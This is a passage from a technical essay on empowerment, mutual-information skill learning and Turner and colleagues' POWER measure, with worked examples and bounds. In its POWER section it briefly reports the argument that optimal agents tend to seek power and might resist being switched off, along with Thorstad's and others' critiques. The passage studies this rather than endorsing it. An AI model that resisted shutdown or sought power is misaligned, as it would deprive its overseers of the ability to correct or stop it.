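Options and maps belong to the agent, whereas empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues first defined it, is a property of the state, given a horizon and a sensor. Learning an option for going to the door doesn't change empowerment, because the option consists of moves that the agent could already make. Similarly, Sutton and colleagues note that an agent with all its single actions can ultimately achieve as much value without options as with them.

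The distinction is less clear if the horizon counts choices instead of steps. In a far corner of the left room, a single move can take the agent to either of two neighbouring cells or leave it where it is, so one choice carries 1.58 bits. With the option, the agent can also reach the door, which raises the figure to 2 bits. The figure therefore depends on both the state and the agent's repertoire. Some programs learn skills by maximising information of this kind.

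Readiness depends on both the agent and the state when time for planning is short. Suppose an agent in the far corner has time for only six rounds of planning after it learns its goal. It can find a route to 19 of the 25 cells in the other room if it has the door option and to none if it doesn't, even though the corner's controllability is the same in both cases.

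## Why skills learned without a task help to reach goals

Someone who knew the layout of the two rooms chose the option for going to the door. Mutual information skill learning produces such behaviours without a task, reward or map. It trains a set of policies, called skills, so that an observer can tell from the behaviour which skill is running.

### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

In each round of training, the program draws a label $z$ at random, say a number from 1 to 50. The agent acts for a while, using a policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ that takes the label as an input. A classifier, usually a neural network, receives some record of the behaviour and gives each label a probability. The more probability it gives to the correct label, the more reward the agent gets. The classifier then learns from the correct label.

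At first the label doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, so the classifier can do no better than chance. But suppose the agent happens to drift left slightly more often when the label is 7. The classifier learns to associate the left with 7, so the agent gets more reward for going left when it has that label, which strengthens the association.

The reward is

$$r = \log_2 q(z \mid s') - \log_2 p(z)$$

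where $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing the label, $s'$ is what the classifier sees, and $q(z \mid s')$ is the probability it gives to the correct label. With 50 equally likely labels, the reward is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 5.64 bits if it is certain and right.

This reward is tied to the mutual information between skill and behaviour:

$$I(Z;S') = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(z \mid s')}{p(z)}\right]$$

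The difficulty is $p(z \mid s')$, the true probability of each label given the behaviour. Computing it requires knowing how often every skill leads to every outcome. Replacing it with the classifier's estimate splits the information into two parts:

$$I(Z;S') = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(z \mid s')}{p(z)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid s')\big)\right]$$

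The first part is the average reward. The second measures the classifier's error and is never negative, so the average reward is a lower bound on the information. Training the classifier reduces the gap between them, and training the policy raises the bound.

A poor classifier can make the bound very loose. Suppose two skills each reach their own store 80% of the time and the other's store otherwise, so the store reached gives 0.28 bits of information about the skill. If the classifier gives the more likely label a probability of 60%, the average reward is 0.15 bits. If it gives that label 99%, the average reward is −0.34 bits, because confident mistakes lower the reward sharply. A low average reward can therefore mean that the classifier is bad, even if the skills are easy to tell apart.

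### End states, visited states and whole paths

In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, the classifier uses an option's start and end states, so options that always end in the same state count as one. In a grid where random pushes disturbed a fifth of the moves, 30 options ended in different small areas after training.

The general version of this method also learns how often to draw each option. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, found that the program can soon end up using only a handful of skills, because it draws the more distinctive ones more often and so trains them more. They therefore draw every skill equally often. They also apply their classifier to each state the agent passes through, which provides a reward at every step, and they reward the agent for acting as randomly as it can. The classifier can still recognise a skill with random actions only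 if that skill keeps the agent well away from the states that other skills visit, so this last reward pushes the skills apart.

A classifier can also use the agent's whole path to identify its label. In *The Journey is the Reward*, Binas, Ozair and Bengio (2019) gave an agent a 9×9-pixel picture with three movable patches. The agent could push on every pixel, but a patch moved only if enough of the pushes on it agreed. With 256 labels, the trained agent needed a median of 9 steps to make its label recognisable, compared with 179 for guessing. In one run, the same picture appeared under two different labels, and the classifier identified both from the paths the agent had taken.

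### From recognisable skills to reachable goals

It is not obvious why such skills would help an agent reach goals. Training teaches the agent to communicate a label to a classifier, and the agent could do this perfectly with gestures, without moving anywhere useful.

To explain why skills learned without a task help to reach goals, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues treat the goal as the message. They match each of the three meanings of reaching a goal with a different record of behaviour.

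| Meaning of reaching a goal | What the classifier should see |
|---|---|
| Persistent goal | The state at a random future time, with later times less likely |
| Exact timing | The state at step $K$ |
| Opportunity window | For each state, whether the agent reached it in time and how soon |

Each of the 30 options in the grid had a 5% chance of ending at every step, so their end states were samples from the state occupancy with a discount of 0.95, which suits persistent goals. If every option had ended after exactly $K$ steps, the same method would have suited goals with exact timing.

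For these two meanings, the link between information and success works in both directions. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely goals and the agent reaches the right one with probability $x$. An observer who sees only the end state can guess that it was the goal, and will be right with probability $x$. A standard result, Fano's inequality, limits how uncertain this observer can still be about the goal, which gives a minimum for the information:

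$$I(G;S') \;\ge\; \log_2 N - h(x) - (1-x)\log_2(N-1)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the entropy of a gamble that succeeds with probability $x$. With four goals and 70% success, there are initially 2 bits of uncertainty about the goal. After the end state is observed, the remaining uncertainty is at most $h(0.7) = 0.88$ bits about whether the agent succeeded, plus $0.3 \times 1.58 = 0.48$ bits about which of the other three goals it was aiming for if it failed. The end state therefore provides at least 0.64 bits of information about the goal, and exactly 0.64 if the agent's misses are spread evenly over the other three places.

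The maximum requires a consistent policy, one that never reaches a goal better by aiming at another. The observer then can't do better than to guess the end state. Such an observer is wrong 30% of the time, and the least uncertainty that allows this comes from sometimes being torn between two equally likely goals. Being torn leaves 1 bit and leads to a wrong guess half the time, so each percentage point of failure costs at least 0.02 bits:

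$$I(G;S') \;\le\; \log_2 N - 2(1-x)$$

With four goals and a 70% success rate, the end state can carry at most 1.4 bits about the goal. An agent with predictable mistakes can come close to this maximum. Suppose an agent always reaches A or B when either is the goal, reaches C 80% of the time and otherwise ends up in B, and always goes to A when the goal is D. It succeeds 70% of the time, and its end state carries 1.31 bits.

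Skill learning can help because the maximum information for a given success rate also sets a minimum success rate for a given amount of information. If a consistent agent's end state carries 1 bit of information about which of four goals it has, the agent must succeed at least half the time. The minimum information for a given success rate implies that it succeeds at most about 81% of the time. At 1.5 bits the agent must succeed at least 75% of the time, and at 2 bits it must always succeed. An inconsistent agent has no such guarantee, as shown by the example of the agent that had learned the lifts the wrong way round.

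To reach goals with its skills, the agent needs a rule that assigns a skill to each goal. Picking the best skill for each goal keeps the policy consistent. If the rule uses all skills equally often, the mutual information between goal and outcome equals the mutual information between skill and outcome, which training maximised.

### How much a perfect score guarantees

When there are many goals and few skills, even a perfect score guarantees little success at reaching the goals. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, in a simple grid, the ideal skills divide the cells evenly between them, and each skill moves the agent around its own region. Four such skills in a grid of 100 cells can score 2 bits, the most that four labels allow. But the agent spends only 1/25 of its time in any one cell of a skill's region, so it scores 4% on persistent goals, compared with 1% if it ignored the goal.

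Four skills that each go to a different cell and stay there also carry 2 bits, if we ignore the time they need to get there. They achieve the same 4% average, by doing perfectly at four goals and failing at the other 96. Both sets of skills score exactly the minimum that 2 bits guarantees for 100 goals, which follows from a simpler bound that also holds at low success rates:

$$x \;\ge\; \frac{2^{I(G;S')}}{N}$$

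The number of labels therefore matters as much as how well the classifier recognises them.

### When the classifier looks at the wrong thing

Skills can also get the maximum score for a kind of diversity that the later task doesn't need. Suppose a hotel and a station have four squares between them. Each of four skills goes from the hotel to a different square in the first step and to the station in the second. A classifier given the whole path can always identify the skill, so the skills score the full 2 bits for path diversity. But every skill puts the agent at the station at step 2. If the agent has to be at its goal at exactly that step, and all six places are equally likely to be the goal, it succeeds one time in six whichever skill it picks, so its goal sensitivity is zero.

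Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues use such a mismatch to show that path diversity gives no reason to expect success at exact timing. Skills trained this way may happen to end in different places, but the training does not favour this.

The same four skills are also useful for an opportunity window, where the agent succeeds if it reaches the goal at any point within two steps. It can reach all four squares and the station in that time, so it succeeds five times in six. The theoretical guarantee is weaker for windows, however. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the information between the goal and the times of first arrival is at least $2\,\mathcal{C}^2$ nats, where $\mathcal{C}$ is the goal sensitivity. If the agent uses the first route whenever the goal is the hotel or the station, its sensitivity is 1/2, so the minimum is 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, compared with an actual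 value of 1.79 bits.

This bound shows that an agent with good control must behave informatively. Someone training skills needs the converse, that informative behaviour leads to success. The paper proves a version of this only under additional assumptions. It is still unknown which measure of diversity is best for windows.

### Skills that no goal selects

Training normally draws every skill equally often, but some goals may come up more often than others. Suppose an agent has one skill for each of the four stores. The skills for A and B always work, but those for C and D both lead to either C or D with equal probability. When all four skills are drawn equally often, the end state carries 1.5 bits of information about the skill. If parcels turn up only in A and B, the agent always succeeds. If they turn up only in C and D, it succeeds half the time, and its end state carries no information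 about its goal. The training score is 1.5 bits in both cases because it covers all four skills, including the two that the agent never uses.

Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues limit the possible gap between the two kinds of information by

$$h(\delta) + \delta \log_2\big(N^2(N-1)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of possible outcomes and $\delta$ is the share of skill use that would have to move from some skills to others to make use even. The limit is zero if goals use all skills equally, but it rises quickly. With four outcomes and a $\delta$ of 0.1, it is already 1.03 bits, more than half of the 2 bits available. In the example with two unused skills, $\delta$ is 0.5 and the limit is 3.79 bits, which says nothing.

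The paper suggests checking how evenly goals use the skills before relying on a high diversity score. Its argument also gives a reason to doubt that adding more and more skills will help, since the agent may rarely need the new ones.

### Running or lying still

The bounds describe what informative skills are good for, but they don't establish whether training will find them. Eysenbach and colleagues reported encouraging results with simulated robots. Without any reward for moving, the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. The hopper, which has one leg, learned to hop and balance. When the researchers later introduced a task reward, robots that started from their best existing skill learned faster than those that started from scratch, although this comparison didn't count the training needed to learn the skills. A second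 program that chose among the skills also learned to get the half-cheetah over hurdles, a task on which standard methods did poorly.

Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, repeated part of this work with 50 skills per robot. The hopper again learned to stride and hop. But none of the half-cheetah's 50 skills was meaningful by their standard, roughly whether it resembled a good solution to the usual running task. The robot held static poses for entire episodes, sometimes lying on its back. The skills still succeeded by the measure used in training, since the classifier's error was low. It is unclear why these results conflict with the original ones, since Božić and colleagues used the original settings and checked their code against the original program.

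The half-cheetah could make its skills distinguishable by lying still in different poses, because its episodes continue after a fall. 17 numbers describe its state, so it can easily find 50 such poses. The hopper's episodes end when it falls, so it has to learn to balance before it can show any other difference between its skills.

The reward also discourages the agent from exploring. In a new state, the classifier might give all 50 labels the same probability, so the agent earns nothing, while in a familiar pose it can earn 5.64 bits at every step. Božić and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents in a maze failed to leave the first room for this reason.

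Whether static poses are a failure depends on the goals. If every state is equally likely to be the goal, as the bounds assume, a robot that can reliably hold 50 poses can reach 50 goals. It is unprepared only if the goals require it to travel. One remedy is to give the classifier only the part of the state that goals are likely to concern. Eysenbach and colleagues tried this with the ant, a four-legged robot. Giving the classifier only the position of the robot's centre of mass made the skills more useful for visiting a series of waypoints.

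### Rewarding distance

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) looked for the ingredients that make skill learning work on harder problems. They started from METRA, a successful method that its designers had presented as an alternative to maximising mutual information. They show that METRA comes close to maximising mutual information, with one important change to the agent's reward.

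In their own simplified version, a label is a direction, represented by an arrow $z$ of length 1. A neural network $\phi$ places every state on a map, and the classifier favours labels that point the way the agent has just moved on the map. Up to a constant, the usual reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ would be

$$(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top} z \;-\; \ln \mathbb{E}_{z'}\left[e^{(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top} z'}\right]$$

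The first term rewards movement in the direction of the label. The second subtracts an amount that grows with the length of the step, whatever its direction. Zheng and colleagues train the map with both terms but reward the agent with only the first. On a two-dimensional map, lengthening a step in the right direction from 1 to 3 raises the reward with both terms only from 0.76 to 1.41, but raises the first term alone from 1 to 3. Dropping the second term therefore gives the agent a much stronger incentive to travel far.

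When Zheng and colleagues kept the second term in the ant's reward, the method failed to discover skills. The best results therefore come from a reward that differs from pure mutual information, so the bounds don't fully explain them.

The map also makes it easy to choose a skill for a new goal, since the agent can take the direction from its current state to the goal. Zheng and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots without further training. They measured the share of time the agent spent at the goal, because an agent can reach a goal and then overshoot it. This measure is close to the score for a persistent goal, whereas counting any visit as a success would be closer to the score for a window. Their method did better than METRA with the ant and somewhat worse with three other robots, and it mostly beat the method of Eysenbach and colleagues. With the half-cheetah, all the methods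 reached goals about equally well. Neither their method nor METRA worked consistently in a game with five connected rooms whose layout changed between episodes.

### Tightening the bound

Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, argue that pure mutual information can work and that earlier methods measured it badly. A classifier trained on the agent's current skills can't recognise skills the agent might adopt next. If a policy change would make skill 7 lead to a new and distinctive place, the change earns too little reward because the classifier has not yet learned to associate that place with skill 7. The agent may then reject changes that would make its skills more diverse.

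Levy and colleagues therefore give the classifier information about the policy it is judging, and train it on slightly altered versions of that policy. In a simple square room, where each skill lasted seven steps, their method reached 8.0 nats, equivalent to about 2,980 distinct skills. *Variational Intrinsic Control* reached 4.1 nats, and the methods of Eysenbach and colleagues and of Zheng and colleagues both scored −0.4. Mutual information can't be negative, so the bound was loose for those two methods, and their scores don't measure how diverse the skills were. A version of the new method whose classifier had no information about the policy is a better test of the diagnosis, and it also reached only 4.1 nats.

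The method takes a lot of computation because it trains a separate classifier for every parameter of the policy. It also needs a model of how actions change the world. Levy and colleagues tested it only in small simulated worlds. In three of them, where the agent saw only images, a program that chose among the method's skills learned to reach goals with less experience than one that chose single actions. They didn't run the same test with skills from the older methods, so it is unclear how much the additional information improved goal-reaching.

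## When an empowered state is a good place to wait for an unknown reward

A goal is a very simple task because only one state gives a reward. A reward function can give every state its own value, so a task might give a small reward in state A, twice as much in B, and a penalty in C. When an agent waits for such a task, the best state it can reach may turn out to be only fairly good.

This breaks the tie between the first two rooms of the warehouse. Suppose each of the four stores gives an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent learns all four rewards before its one lift ride. From Room 1 it gets the better of A and B, which is worth 0.667 on average. From Room 2 it chooses between the average of A and B and the average of C and D, and the better of those is worth only 0.617 on average. Averages differ from each other less than single rewards do, so the agent gains less by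 choosing between them.

Room 2 can't be worth more than Room 1 under any reward distribution that treats the stores alike. The larger of the two averages is at most the average of max(A, C) and max(B, D), and each of these has the same expected value as max(A, B). If only one store gives a reward, the two rooms are worth the same.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure how well placed an agent is for a whole range of reward functions. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

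$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

where $V^*_R(s)$ is the value of state $s$ to an agent that acts optimally for the reward function $R$. The average runs over a reward prior, a probability distribution that says which reward functions the agent might face. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't influence that payment. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average payment per step.

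If the prior puts a reward of 1 on one random state and 0 everywhere else, POWER equals the best possible average score for persistent goals. POWER therefore extends readiness for persistent goals from single goals to any rewards.

If an agent can step from its current state to any of $n$ end states and stay there, it will pick the one with the highest reward, so the current state's POWER is the expected maximum of $n$ rewards. If these rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, all of them lie below $x$ with probability $x^n$, and the expected maximum is $n/(n+1)$. This is 1/2 for one end state, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three, so the third end state adds half as much as the second. A state adds less to POWER if the agent can't stay there. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state that it must leave at once. The POWER of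 its current state approaches 7/12 as the discount factor approaches 1.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that POWER mixes control with luck, since a state that gives the agent high reward whatever it does has high POWER. If the prior treats all states alike, luck is the same everywhere and doesn't affect the ranking. In the example with two end states, an agent that ignored the rewards would average 1/2 instead of 2/3, so choosing adds only 1/6. Under other priors, one has to subtract the luck explicitly, as goal sensitivity does.

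POWER can measure a kind of control that empowerment misses. For example, two towns might each have two places for lunch and two for dinner. In the first town, each lunch place leads to its own dinner place. In the second, the agent can combine any lunch place with any dinner place. Empowerment is 1 bit for lunch and 1 bit for dinner in both towns, because it is calculated for one moment at a time. With independent uniform rewards, the best day's total reward averages 1.23 in the first town and 1.33 in the second. Turner and colleagues use a similar example to argue that POWER suits decision processes better.

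Both measures describe what a state allows, which may be more than the agent can actually achieve. For example, a lottery player has a winning policy available, which is to pick the right number. Turner and colleagues describe a state with three end states, two of which the agent can each reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. The state's POWER is 3/4, but to an agent that will never find those actions it is worth 1/2, less than a state with two easy exits. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy for each reward with the policy the agent would actually use.

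### Why more options usually mean more POWER

Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much POWER under most reward priors. To compare options, they list the pattern of future visits that each policy produces from each state. State $s$ has at least as many options as $s'$ if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns the list for $s'$ into part of the list for $s$. The list for $s'$ can leave out patterns that are not the single best choice for any reward.

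"Most" means that if we take any reward prior and shuffle which state gets which reward in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled priors give $s$ the higher POWER as give it to $s'$. For example, suppose $s$ leads to A or B, $s'$ leads only to C, and the three places have rewards of 1, 2 and 10 in some order. The reward of 10 is in A or B in four of the six orders, so $s$ has more POWER in those four and $s'$ has more in the other two. The proof pairs the shuffled priors. Whenever $s'$ has the higher POWER under one prior, the swap of state names that relates the two lists turns it into a prior under which $s$ does. If the original prior treats all states alike, shuffling doesn't change it, so $s$ has at least as much POWER under that prior itself.

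The condition is strict, since one slightly unreliable lift can spoil the match between the lists. It is easier to satisfy when the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, because then only the places and cycles where the agent can end up have to match, however it gets there.

A related theorem concerns agents that already know their reward. One action's region may contain a copy of the region another action leads to. If no third action leads to either region, the first action is optimal under at least as many shuffles of the reward as the second. But optimal actions don't always favour states with more POWER. In one of Turner and colleagues' environments, the best first move leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 twice as often as to a neighbouring state with a POWER of 3/4. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the power-seeking tendency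 to agents that don't act optimally, as long as changing some parameter can redirect them from one outcome to others.

Turner and colleagues asked whether AI systems would tend to resist being switched off, since being off leaves an agent with only one future. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, responds with a thought experiment that replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move about freely and count sheep but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rewards favour going there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all these states about equally, but then the number of states was already a poor guide to what such an agent would prefer.

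Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so shuffling them reveals little about what it will do. The shuffled versions matter to an agent still waiting to learn its rewards, but only if it has reason to think them equally likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations, no useful notion of power ranks an agent's options without information about its final goals.

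### Skills as corners

POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any reward, but an agent with a limited set of skills can only choose among those, at least at first. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) ask which skills mutual information training would ideally produce and what those skills are good for.

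Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its state occupancies. With three states, all possible points lie in a triangle, and those the agent can achieve form a smaller shape inside it. This shape has flat sides because an agent that can achieve two points can also achieve any mixture of them. The agent's average reward is the sum of each state's occupancy times its reward, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. Some corner of the shape is therefore always optimal, and every corner is optimal for some reward.

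The mutual information between skills and states equals the average divergence of each skill's occupancy from the mean occupancy across skills. Maximising it places the skills at corners that are equally far from this mean, and any corner closer to the mean gets no skill.

Suppose an agent can take one of three lifts. The first goes to A 90% of the time and to B and C 5% of the time each. The second goes to B 90% of the time and to A and C 5% of the time each. The third goes to A and B 45% of the time each and to C 10% of the time. If the agent has one skill for each of the first two lifts, the destination distribution of each is 0.67 bits from the average of the two, while that of the third lift is only 0.03 bits from it. Adding a skill for the third lift would lower the mutual information, so ideal training leaves it out, even though the third lift is the best one to take when only C gives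 a reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, barring coincidences, there are at most as many distinct skills as states. There can be as many corners as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is about $3\times10^{17}$ for 25 cells and five moves. An agent that just picks its best skill will therefore fall short of the optimum for many rewards, however many skill labels it trains with.

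The skills do provide a good starting point for further learning. Let $\rho$ be the occupancy an agent starts from, and let an adversary choose the reward $r$. The agent then moves to a new occupancy $\rho'$ and pays for how far it has moved. Eysenbach and colleagues show that

$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{r}\,\min_{\rho'}\Big[\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho'}[r] + \text{KL}(\rho' \,\|\, \rho)\Big] = \max I(Z;S)$$

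where $\rho^+$ is the best achievable occupancy, so the first two terms measure the reward the agent still misses. The best starting point is the average occupancy of the skills, which the agent gets by picking a skill at random.

If an agent can reach either of two destinations with certainty and starts from an even mixture of them, it needs at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, of information to commit to either. If it started from a mixture of 90% and 10%, the adversary could put a huge reward on the rarer destination, and committing to it would take $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. However, the theorem assumes that the agent can move straight to a new occupancy without first finding out how to achieve it, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a somewhat unrealistic model of learning.

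### Empowerment as a radius

Their analysis takes the starting state as given. An agent choosing where to wait needs to compare starting states, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* uses the same shapes to do so. For each starting state $s$, let $\mathcal{P}(s)$ be the set of occupancies that the agent can achieve from there. Then potential empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \min_{q}\,\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s)} \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

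This formula gives the radius of the set. The centre, $q$, is the distribution whose distance to the farthest achievable occupancy is smallest, and the radius is that distance. For example, when the agent in Room 1 used the faulty lift 40% of the time, the mixture was A 80% of the time and B 20%. This mixture is the centre, and both lifts had the same divergence from it, 0.322 bits, which is the radius.

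A state is highly empowered if very different futures can start there. The paper calls such states central, but the centre in the formula is a distribution over future states, which need not correspond to the middle of the map.

We can also interpret the same quantity as time saved. Suppose an agent repeatedly starts from the same state and runs one skill until a random stopping time. We count the attempts until it first stops at some target $s_+$. If it draws a new skill for each attempt, it needs $1/p(s_+)$ attempts on average, where $p(s_+)$ is the chance of stopping there, averaged over skills. If it uses skill $z$ every time, it needs $1/p(s_+ \mid z)$ on average. Effective empowerment is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first number to the second, and potential empowerment is the maximum of that average.

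From a crossing with four reliable roads, a traveller who picks roads at random needs four attempts on average to reach a given town, and one who commits to the right road needs one. The ratio is 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2 bits. With the two actions that are 80% accurate, committing to one action cuts the expected number of attempts from 2 to 1.25 if the agent aimed at the correct target, but raises it to 5 if the agent aimed at the wrong one. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios 2/1.25 and 2/5, with weights of 80% and 20%, gives 0.28 bits, as before. These weights reflect how often a skill leads to each place, which may differ from how often a later task will require that place.

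### A key and a door

*The Geometry of Empowerment* computes potential empowerment in several small grids and trains an agent to seek it. In an open room of 5×5 cells, the agent walks to the middle and stays there, because from there its skills can reach the rest of the room.

In another 5×5 grid, walls form a hallway, and the agent can enter the cells beyond it only with a key. The key is at the top of the hallway, and the agent starts at the bottom. The agent walks to the top, picks up the key and returns to the middle. Being in the middle cell without the key is a different state from being there with it, and has fewer possible futures. An agent that only looked for the geometrical centre would have no reason to fetch the key.

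The third experiment uses an 8×8 grid divided in two by a wall with one opening. When the opening is in the middle of the wall, it has the highest empowerment. When it is in a corner, the most empowered location depends on how far ahead the agent looks. At a discount of 0.5, empowerment is highest in the middle of each half. At 0.95, it is highest at the opening, where different skills lead quickly to different halves. The best options in Solway and colleagues' grids also led to this kind of bottleneck.

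The values are approximate because a grid has too many corners to list. The program instead draws 500 random rewards for each starting cell in the open room and finds the optimal corner for each reward. It also needs a model of how every move works. The grids illustrate the theory, but they don't test whether an agent that waits in an empowered state does better when a task arrives.

### What one bit guarantees

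One-step empowerment is at most the logarithm of the number of effectively distinct actions, a limit that *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) also proves. For single goals, this limit sets a minimum success rate. If there are eight equally likely goals, a state with 2 bits of empowerment must allow a success rate of at least 4/8. *The Geometry of Empowerment* looks for a similar minimum for arbitrary rewards.

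The measure here is adaptation, the return an agent gets by picking its best existing skill after the reward function is revealed. The reward prior draws each state's reward independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $N$, where $N$ is the number of states. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) uses similarly neutral priors to determine what an agent should learn before it has a task.

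The variance grows with $N$ so that it doesn't matter how the world is divided into states. Suppose a chalk line splits each store into two states, and every skill that reaches the store lands on either side equally often. The agent's expected reward at a store is then the average of two independent rewards, which has half the variance of one. Doubling the variance of each reward compensates for this. This scaling doesn't solve the Dreamland problem, because there the agent can choose among the extra states.

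With $d_z$ for the occupancy of skill $z$ from state $s$, the theorem is

$$J(s) = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_z \sum_{s'} d_z(s')\,r(s')\Big] \;\ge\; \frac{I(Z;S_+)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad c = \max_{x>0}\frac{\ln(1+x)}{\sqrt{x}} \approx 0.80$$

The information is measured in nats, and the denominator is about 2.02. One bit is 0.693 nats, so one bit of information guarantees an adaptation of about 0.34. Without any choice of skill, the average would be 0, so the entire 0.34 is a gain from knowing the reward.

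The proof has two steps. First, compare the agent with one that can choose only between some skill $z$ and a skill picked at random. The better of two returns equals their midpoint plus half the gap between them. The midpoint averages to zero, because all rewards do. The gap is normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the distance between the occupancy of $z$ and the average occupancy:

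$$u_z = \sqrt{N\sum_{s'}\big(d_z(s') - \bar d(s')\big)^2}$$

Half the average size of such a gap is $u_z/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so adaptation is at least that large for every skill. Second, the information the skills carry is at most $c$ times the root mean square of the distances $u_z$, so it is small if all the skills lie close to the average. Combining the two gives the bound.

Both steps loosen the bound. With two end states that can be reached with certainty, each skill lies at a distance of 1 from the average, so the first step guarantees an adaptation of 0.40 and the second lowers this to 0.34, while the true adaptation is 0.80. With ten such end states, the guarantee is 1.14 and the true figure is 4.87, so the bound becomes looser as the number of skills grows. Unreliable actions also loosen it. If each of two actions is 80% accurate, the guarantee drops to 0.10, while the true adaptation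 drops to 0.48.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) had already proved a related bound, that a person's average reward is at least proportional to the square root of effective empowerment. That result requires a long enough horizon, rewards spread evenly over the states, and a person who chooses better actions more often than worse ones. The newer theorem holds for any horizon and any set of skills.

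### Two sharp outcomes or three blurred ones

An agent can't tell from a floor which of two states is better. *The Geometry of Empowerment* shows this with an example. From the first state, the agent can reliably reach either of two end states. The second state has three end states, and each skill reaches its own 77% of the time and each of the others 12% of the time. The first state has more empowerment (1 bit against 0.57) but less adaptation (0.80 against 0.95).

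The comparison isn't quite fair, because the variance of each reward equals the number of end states, so rewards vary more in the second case. If both states belong to one world with three end states, the rewards are the same for both and the order of adaptation reverses. Making the second state slightly more reliable restores the conclusion, as the last row of the table shows.

| State | Empowerment | Adaptation, own reward scale | Adaptation, same rewards |
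|---|---|---|---|
| Two end states, always reached | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Three end states, 77% accurate | 0.57 bits | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Three end states, 85% accurate | 0.83 bits | 1.14 | 1.14 |

On equal terms, the two measures disagree when the accuracy is between about 78% and 90%. They also disagree under other priors that treat all outcomes alike. For example, if rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the state with two sure outcomes is worth 0.667 and the state with three outcomes and 85% accuracy is worth 0.694.

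As with single goals, misses reduce information more than they reduce reward. A skill that misses 15% of the time still collects most of the reward it aims for, and here it also collects some reward from the end states it reaches when it misses.

### Many futures that are worth the same

In continuous spaces, the disagreement between empowerment and the gain from being able to choose has no limit. Suppose 1,024 targets lie within one centimetre of some point, and the agent can reach any of them in one step and stay there. With a discount of 0.9, its choice carries 9 bits. But if rewards change by at most 1 per metre, the returns of any two skills differ by at most 0.018, so the agent gains almost nothing from being able to choose. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that this is possible for any number of skills in a region of any size. With a continuous range of targets, the gain can be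 arbitrarily small even though empowerment is infinite.

The theorem for finite worlds remains correct here, but its prior gives every state an independent reward, so two states very close together could have very different rewards. Few real tasks are like that. Adding noise, as Jung and colleagues did, makes empowerment finite again. To make it useful as well, the noise has to blur exactly those differences between states that are unlikely to affect the reward, so choosing the noise requires some knowledge of the rewards.

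One can also build the smoothness into the prior over rewards. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) trains agents for several kinds of unknown reward, including single goals and rewards that tend to be similar in successive states. POWER and adaptation can use such a prior directly, but empowerment can't, because its definition doesn't include a prior over rewards.

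### Rewards that favour some states

Even in a small finite world, the guarantee depends on the prior being even-handed. *The Geometry of Empowerment* describes an uneven prior by the variance of the rewards in each direction, where a direction is a pattern such as "A gives more reward and B gives less". The guarantee shrinks with the square root of the smallest variance. If the smallest variance is a quarter of what it is under the even-handed prior, the guarantee halves. If it is zero, meaning that some pattern never occurs, there is no guarantee.

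In the extreme case, the skills differ only in ways that never affect the reward. Suppose a corridor leads to ten offices that all give the same reward, though nobody knows in advance how large it will be. An agent in the corridor has $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, of empowerment but gains nothing from choosing among the offices. A landing with doors to two stores, whose rewards vary separately, has only 1 bit and is the better place to wait, but an agent that follows empowerment would choose the corridor.

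*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* says that empowerment has the advantage of needing no reward prior and the drawback of being disconnected from reward. Both points describe the same property: an agent that maximises empowerment cannot use what it knows about its likely rewards.

### What is left of the preparedness hypothesis

Salge and colleagues suggested that motivating an artificial agent with empowerment could help it with many later tasks. *The Geometry of Empowerment* calls its results a partial answer, because the suggestion has a provable basis in finite worlds with even-handed rewards but isn't true in general.

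The theorem gives a stronger reason to avoid states with no empowerment than to seek the state with the most. Under the theorem's reward prior, a state with no empowerment allows no adaptation, and any empowerment ensures a gain. But when two states both offer a fair amount of control, the one with more empowerment may be the worse choice. An agent with any idea of its likely rewards should compare the states' average values instead.

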